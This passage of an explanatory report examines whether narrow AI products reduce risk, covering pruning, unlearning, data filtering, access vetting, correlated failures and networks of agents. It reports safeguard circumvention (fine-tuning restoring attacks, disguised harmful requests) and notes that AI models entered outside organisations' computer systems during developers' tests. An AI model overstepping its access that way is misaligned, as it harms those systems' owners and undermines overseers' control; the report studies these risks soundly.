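The first experiment used an artificial task based on parity, or whether a row of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. The row 1, 0, 1, 1 contains three ones, so its parity is odd. Each example had 64 digits, and a small neural network had to learn from the correct answers which digits mattered. Four simple skills each depended on a different set of four digits, and a composite skill depended on all 16.

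Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple skills and the composite skill together, and 27 learned the composite skill. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite skill alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The networks don't try every combination, but these numbers give an idea of how much harder the composite skill is to find directly. A network that already has the simple skills only needs to combine four answers.

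If law or medicine resembles this task, a model may need broad training to become good at even one subject. But Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. They point out that driverless cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. A legal model seems more likely to need it, because disputes can concern almost anything, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

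### Removing abilities from a general model

A developer could also train a general model and then remove the skills the product doesn't need. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network, such as individual neurons. Pruning would be simple if each skill had its own neurons.

In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, skills were often too entangled to prune cleanly. They trained networks on two composite skills, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first skill. A little further training often brought back part of the second. The amount of entanglement varied with the network's random starting point. In these small networks, the researchers couldn't recover the second skill if they had trained the network to rely on fewer neurons before pruning.

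Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. This took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after some further training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The model's knowledge of Python was apparently spread widely through the network. They didn't test what else the pruned model could still do, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning removes other abilities.

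Unlearning aims directly at removal. It changes a trained model so that the model loses a chosen ability or body of knowledge. Developers usually begin with examples of what the model should forget, but they can't collect every harmful question or every way of asking it. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, instead specify what the model should keep and try to make it forget everything else. Their method works as follows:

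1. The model generates a large amount of varied text, which serves as a sample of what it knows.
2. Further training makes the model worse at predicting this text, until it treats every possible next word as about equally likely.
3. The same training includes examples from the field to be kept, such as medical questions with good answers.
4. In use, if a request leaves the model's predictions close to random, separate software replaces the output with a fixed refusal.

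A number between 0 and 1, written λ, sets the balance between the second and third steps. The training minimises

λ × (forgetting loss) + (1 − λ) × (retention loss),

so a higher λ puts more weight on forgetting. Sasaki and colleagues used 0.6 for three of their four medical models and 0.95 for the other. The results for the largest, OLMo-2-7B, were as follows.

| Test | Original model | After ordinary medical fine-tuning | After Exclusive Unlearning |
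|---|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 50.6% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Plain harmful requests that succeeded | 0.9% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | 29.2% | 45.9% | 0.3% |

The middle column shows that fine-tuning on harmless medical examples made the model more likely to help with harmful requests, which is a risk for specialist firms. Exclusive Unlearning nearly eliminated these failures and kept most of the medical ability, but it also destroyed harmless abilities. The same model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, which would be a drawback if a nurse asked a medical product to work out a dose.

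The procedure left the model with some knowledge outside medicine. It still answered 48% of easy four-choice science questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Sasaki and colleagues found that many of the general questions it still answered correctly were about health or biology. A company that used this method to limit a chatbot to medicine would therefore also leave it with some knowledge of neighbouring subjects that the company had not chosen.

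Further training can also reverse much of the effect. After Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a narrowed model on just 400 general examples, about 40% of attacks succeeded again, so the harmful abilities were evidently still in the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it this way, unlike a customer who can only send messages to a help desk model. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, and cite earlier work that found similar weaknesses in other unlearning methods. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so the method may behave differently in the models behind leading products.

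In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are similarly doubtful about unlearning. They write that removing a dangerous ability entirely would be ideal but is "elusive technically", and that unlearning may harm useful abilities too much for developers to use it.

### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent an ability from forming by removing the relevant documents before training. Because the model never learns from those documents, this avoids the problem of abilities that unlearning hides but doesn't erase. However, the documents are hard to find in full. Sasaki and colleagues consider it unrealistic to remove all harmful content in advance from collections as large as those used to train language models.

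Suppose a training collection has 10 billion documents, and one in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject. A filter that finds 99% of those million documents still leaves 10,000 in the collection. If it also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents, about 100 million of them are lost. Whether a model can still learn the dangerous subject depends on what the remaining 10,000 documents contain and how much the model can work out from related material.

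The parity experiment suggests that filtering may also remove documents that look irrelevant to a subject but teach simple skills it requires. Similarly, when Sasaki and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network only on the examples they wanted to keep, it never learned basic language and scored close to zero. Filtering out one dangerous subject is therefore more practical than filtering out everything except medicine.

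Filtering is also an expensive way to produce narrow models for many customers, because the developer has to decide what to leave out before the initial training and repeat that training for each different selection. Unlearning and pruning can at least start from one general model. Filtering makes more commercial sense for a subject that hardly any customer wants, because the developer can remove it once and sell the same model to everyone.

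### Who would pay for missing abilities

An airline's AI refund desk handles refunds equally well whether its model has no knowledge of chemistry or only has instructions not to discuss it. The airline will therefore pay to remove that knowledge only if doing so avoids costs that a cheaper restriction would not.

Suppose the airline spends $5,000 setting up instructions and a filter for each new version of the model, while unlearning and retesting would cost $100,000. If the supplier releases three versions a year, unlearning costs an extra $285,000 annually. An airline that loses $50,000 a year to off-topic answers would not pay for unlearning even if it worked perfectly. Chipotle's experience suggests that such losses are often small.

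The developer has even less reason to remove abilities. It can rent one general model to many kinds of customer, and if an airline leaves, the developer can sell that capacity to someone else. A model limited to air travel would have fewer possible buyers, and the developer would have to maintain and update it separately. Dangerous abilities can also be controlled without removing them. Shah and colleagues propose monitoring how people use such abilities and limiting access to vetted users, which would let the developer keep selling them to customers it trusts.

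Some customers might pay for a narrower model because pruning has made it smaller and cheaper to run, but they wouldn't necessarily care whether the unwanted abilities were really gone. Exclusive Unlearning offers no such saving, because it changes the model's parameters without reducing their number.

Other buyers might need to prove that a product can't do something. A help-desk supplier could use a narrowed model to support a claim that its chatbot can't discuss other subjects, and an insurer might charge a lower premium for such a model. Both would want evidence that still holds after the model is fine-tuned again. But if a well-tested restriction cost less and satisfied the court or the insurer, the developer wouldn't need to remove any capabilities.

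The strongest reason to remove an ability may be to protect people who never buy the product. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, the potential victims benefit, but they can't pay the developer for the sales it gives up. A developer might still remove the ability because of its own safety policy or because it expects to be held liable. Otherwise, somebody would have to require the removal or pay for it.

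## Which risks a narrower product reduces and which remain

How much a narrower product reduces a risk depends on where the risk arises. An airline that stops its AI help desk from discussing chemistry protects its passengers from advice the airline hasn't tested, but it does little to protect the public from chemical weapons, because people can still ask other products built on the same model.

| Risk | Where it arises | Effect of narrowing the product |
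|---|---|---|
| Mistakes outside the product's competence | Questions the maker never tested | Large, if the restrictions hold |
| Over-reliance | Users' trust in the answers | Unclear, because users may trust a specialist product more |
| Misuse through the product | Users with harmful aims | Large for that product, perhaps small across society |
| Harmful actions by an agent | The tools and accounts a company gives it | Large if the company cuts permissions, small if it cuts only topics |
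| Theft or open release | The model itself | Almost none |
| The developer's internal use | The developer's own computers | None directly |
| Failures shared by many products | The model they have in common | Small, unless makers use different models |

### Mistakes and misplaced trust

AI models often do worse in unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues list this among the main reliability problems of general-purpose AI, and cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A help desk product that handles only refunds avoids medical questions.

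Even a small share of off-topic questions can cause many of a product's mistakes. Suppose a help desk assistant answers a million questions a year. It gets 1% of the 950,000 questions about flights wrong and 10% of the 50,000 questions about anything else. The off-topic questions are a twentieth of the total but cause 5,000 of the 14,500 mistakes. If the assistant refuses four in five off-topic questions, mistakes fall to 10,500. The 9,500 mistakes about flights remain, and only better testing or a better model will reduce them. One department is responsible for the help desk, so it is at least clearer who has to fix them.

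A narrower product's effect on over-reliance is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues warn that people tend to trust confident-sounding answers uncritically, and a specialist product may encourage this because customers expect it to know its subject. Suppose a general assistant gets 2% of answers wrong, and users check half of its answers and catch every error in those. They then act on a wrong answer 1% of the time. If a specialist product gets only 1% wrong but users check just a tenth of its answers, they act on a wrong answer 0.9% of the time, almost as often as with the general assistant, even though the specialist product makes half as many errors.

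### What an agent is allowed to do

The harm an AI agent can do depends more on its authority than on its subject. Bengio and colleagues point to how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could set up new servers or copy a model's weights, while a customer-service chatbot can do neither. Even a very narrow product can have dangerous authority. For example, a mistake by software that only balances an electricity grid could black out a city.

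Limits on authority also let a company calculate its worst-case loss. If a refund agent can pay up to $500 at a time and make 200 payments before anyone reviews them, the company can lose at most $100,000 between reviews. Halving either limit halves that figure. Banning unrelated tasks, such as writing poems, doesn't change it. But companies often want to give their assistants more authority over time, as Delta and Air India do.

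### Refused users can go elsewhere

A company that stops misuse of its own product may only send the user to another one. Suppose 1,000 people a year get harmful help from a product, and its maker adds restrictions that stop 900 of them. If 80% of those 900 try another product and half of those who try succeed, 360 still get harmful help. The total across all products then falls from 1,000 to 460, although the maker's own records show a fall to 100. If all 900 switch to a product that refuses nothing, the total stays at 1,000.

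Serious attackers have little reason to start with a narrow product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A help-desk chatbot would be a poor tool for most of these even without restrictions.

Attackers also don't have to use the leading developers' products. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributes attackers' falling costs largely to ready-made hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency also says that these tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. If that is right, restrictions are most useful when they make attacks slower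 and more expensive, which restricting one product does little to achieve while other models remain cheap.

Restricting one product still rarely drives all misuse elsewhere, because some people act on impulse and give up after a refusal, and others don't know how to run an open model. Restricting many products at once would leave fewer easy alternatives, but the most determined users would be the last to give up.

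### Limits on users instead of topics

A product that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject also refuses people with good reasons to ask about it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus that evades immunity could ask this in the same words, so a filter based only on the wording can't distinguish them.

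Wybitul proposes that developers sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set a check for each. An identity check might unlock laboratory methods of moderate risk, while the most dangerous material would require a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse requests in a category until the user passed its check. These checks would make it harder to split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. Without them, an attacker could put each question to a different narrow product, and no company would see the whole plan.

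Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost under $2 per user and that even a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul acknowledges drawbacks. It links people's names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and it could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates.

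Anthropic already uses vetted access for cybersecurity. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills used to find and fix a flaw also help people exploit it. Verified professionals face fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers.

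| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

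Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden in every tier. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

The programme also gives firms a reason to build narrow products. Membership covers only a firm's own security work, and the firm needs separate approval to sell a service based on it. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. A vetted firm can therefore sell the results of a dangerous ability without giving customers access to that ability.

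OpenAI has also moved from restricting what its models do towards verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and that they earn money from the access they grant. A security firm they turn down may lose customers to one they accept.

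Illegal resale also weakens vetting, because a buyer who uses someone else's account avoids the identity check. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace, at least every seven days, the keys that let their software use its models. A stolen key therefore soon stops working, but a member who resells access can keep supplying new ones.

### Theft, open release and use inside the developer

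Instructions, filters and tool limits are separate from a model's weights, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the restrictions that other companies put around it. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove many of the safeguards that developers build into such models. If a developer truly erased an ability, the copies would lack it too, but unlearning doesn't yet achieve this reliably.

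Developers also run models themselves, often before any customer can. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' computer systems during the developers' own tests, according to a September assessment by Anthropic and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Restrictions on customer products did not apply to those tests, so narrower products would not have prevented this.

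Selling narrow products may even increase these risks indirectly. In the game that Laufer and colleagues describe, a developer invests more in its general model as more specialist firms build on it. Sales of help desks and contract tools could therefore pay for a more capable model, which would do more damage if someone stole it or the developer lost control of it during a test.

### A hundred products on one model

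Suppose 100 companies build narrow products on the same model, and each product has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one product fails is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%.

It is unrealistic to assume that the products fail independently, because they share a model. A bad update, a gap in the training data or a new way to trick the model could affect all of them at once. At the opposite extreme, all 100 products fail together in 5% of months and none fails in the rest. In a middle case, the model itself might fail in 2% of months and cause every product to fail, while the remaining failures are independent.

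| | Independent failures | Partly shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a month | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one product fails | 99.4% | 95.6% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 2% | 5% |

Assuming that failures are independent therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure and greatly understates the chance of a widespread one. A hundred failures in one month can also do more harm than a hundred spread over 20 months, because customers have no working product to turn to when the failures coincide.

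Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two systems make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The total can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With two error rates of 5%, a correlation of 0.36 gives

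0.25% + 1.71% = 1.96%,

about eight times the 0.25% expected from independent errors. At 0.26 the result is still about 1.5%. These correlations come from judgments about statements, so they are only a rough guide to how finished products fail.

Buying models from different developers may reduce the risk of shared errors less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

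Having several models vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

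### What research on monoculture adds

Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one system "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that everybody plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. An algorithm may be the most accurate choice for each employer alone, yet employers as a group can make worse decisions when they all use it. A second employer using the same ranking of applicants adds no new information, whereas an independent ranking might identify a good applicant the first one missed.

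Kim and colleagues tested the effect on applicants using real résumés and job descriptions. In their simulation, each employer interviews the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all 20 used one model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same quarter. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the overlap is error.

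Products built on the same model can still produce different outcomes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made decisions more alike, but that the effect of sharing a general-purpose model depended on how developers adapted it. Makers of narrow products may therefore be able to reduce shared failures by adapting the model differently. This need not lower accuracy, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of correlated failures among deployed agents is still limited.

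Products that rely on the same model can also fail together if its supplier withdraws it. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Its other models stayed available, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Forrester's *Total Recall* says the damage was probably small because few companies had built the models into their products yet, but it calls reliance on a single supplier a risk to business continuity. A narrow product that ran only on Fable 5, such as a refund desk, would have stopped working just as a general assistant that ran only on it would.

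### Narrow services that combine

Drexler argued that bounded services would be safer than one general agent, but people can connect bounded services into a much broader system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider whether general intelligence might first appear as a network of agents with different skills. In their example, a coordinating agent has three others find company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends. Together they produce a financial report that none could have produced alone.

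Permissions can combine, just as skills can. One product may be able to read customer records and another to send messages, with neither able to do both. Each passes its own safety test, but once somebody connects them, a single bad instruction could send the records to a stranger.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect common standards to make it easier to connect agents. A better coordinator could then suddenly widen a network's abilities, and people might not notice because nobody tests the whole network as one product. The researchers suggest monitoring for tasks that a group of agents can do but no single member can. They also propose keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet and from real financial systems.

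Their plan relies on several layers of defence, and they say it would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet if the agents and the systems that monitor them all run on the same model.

Connecting narrow agents doesn't guarantee that they will work well together. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a team with complementary skills can do more than any single member. But the paper also cites OpenAI researchers who found that agents trained together easily fall into working separately instead of dividing the job. Companies have good reason to solve this problem, which would remove one of the practical barriers that now keep these products narrow.
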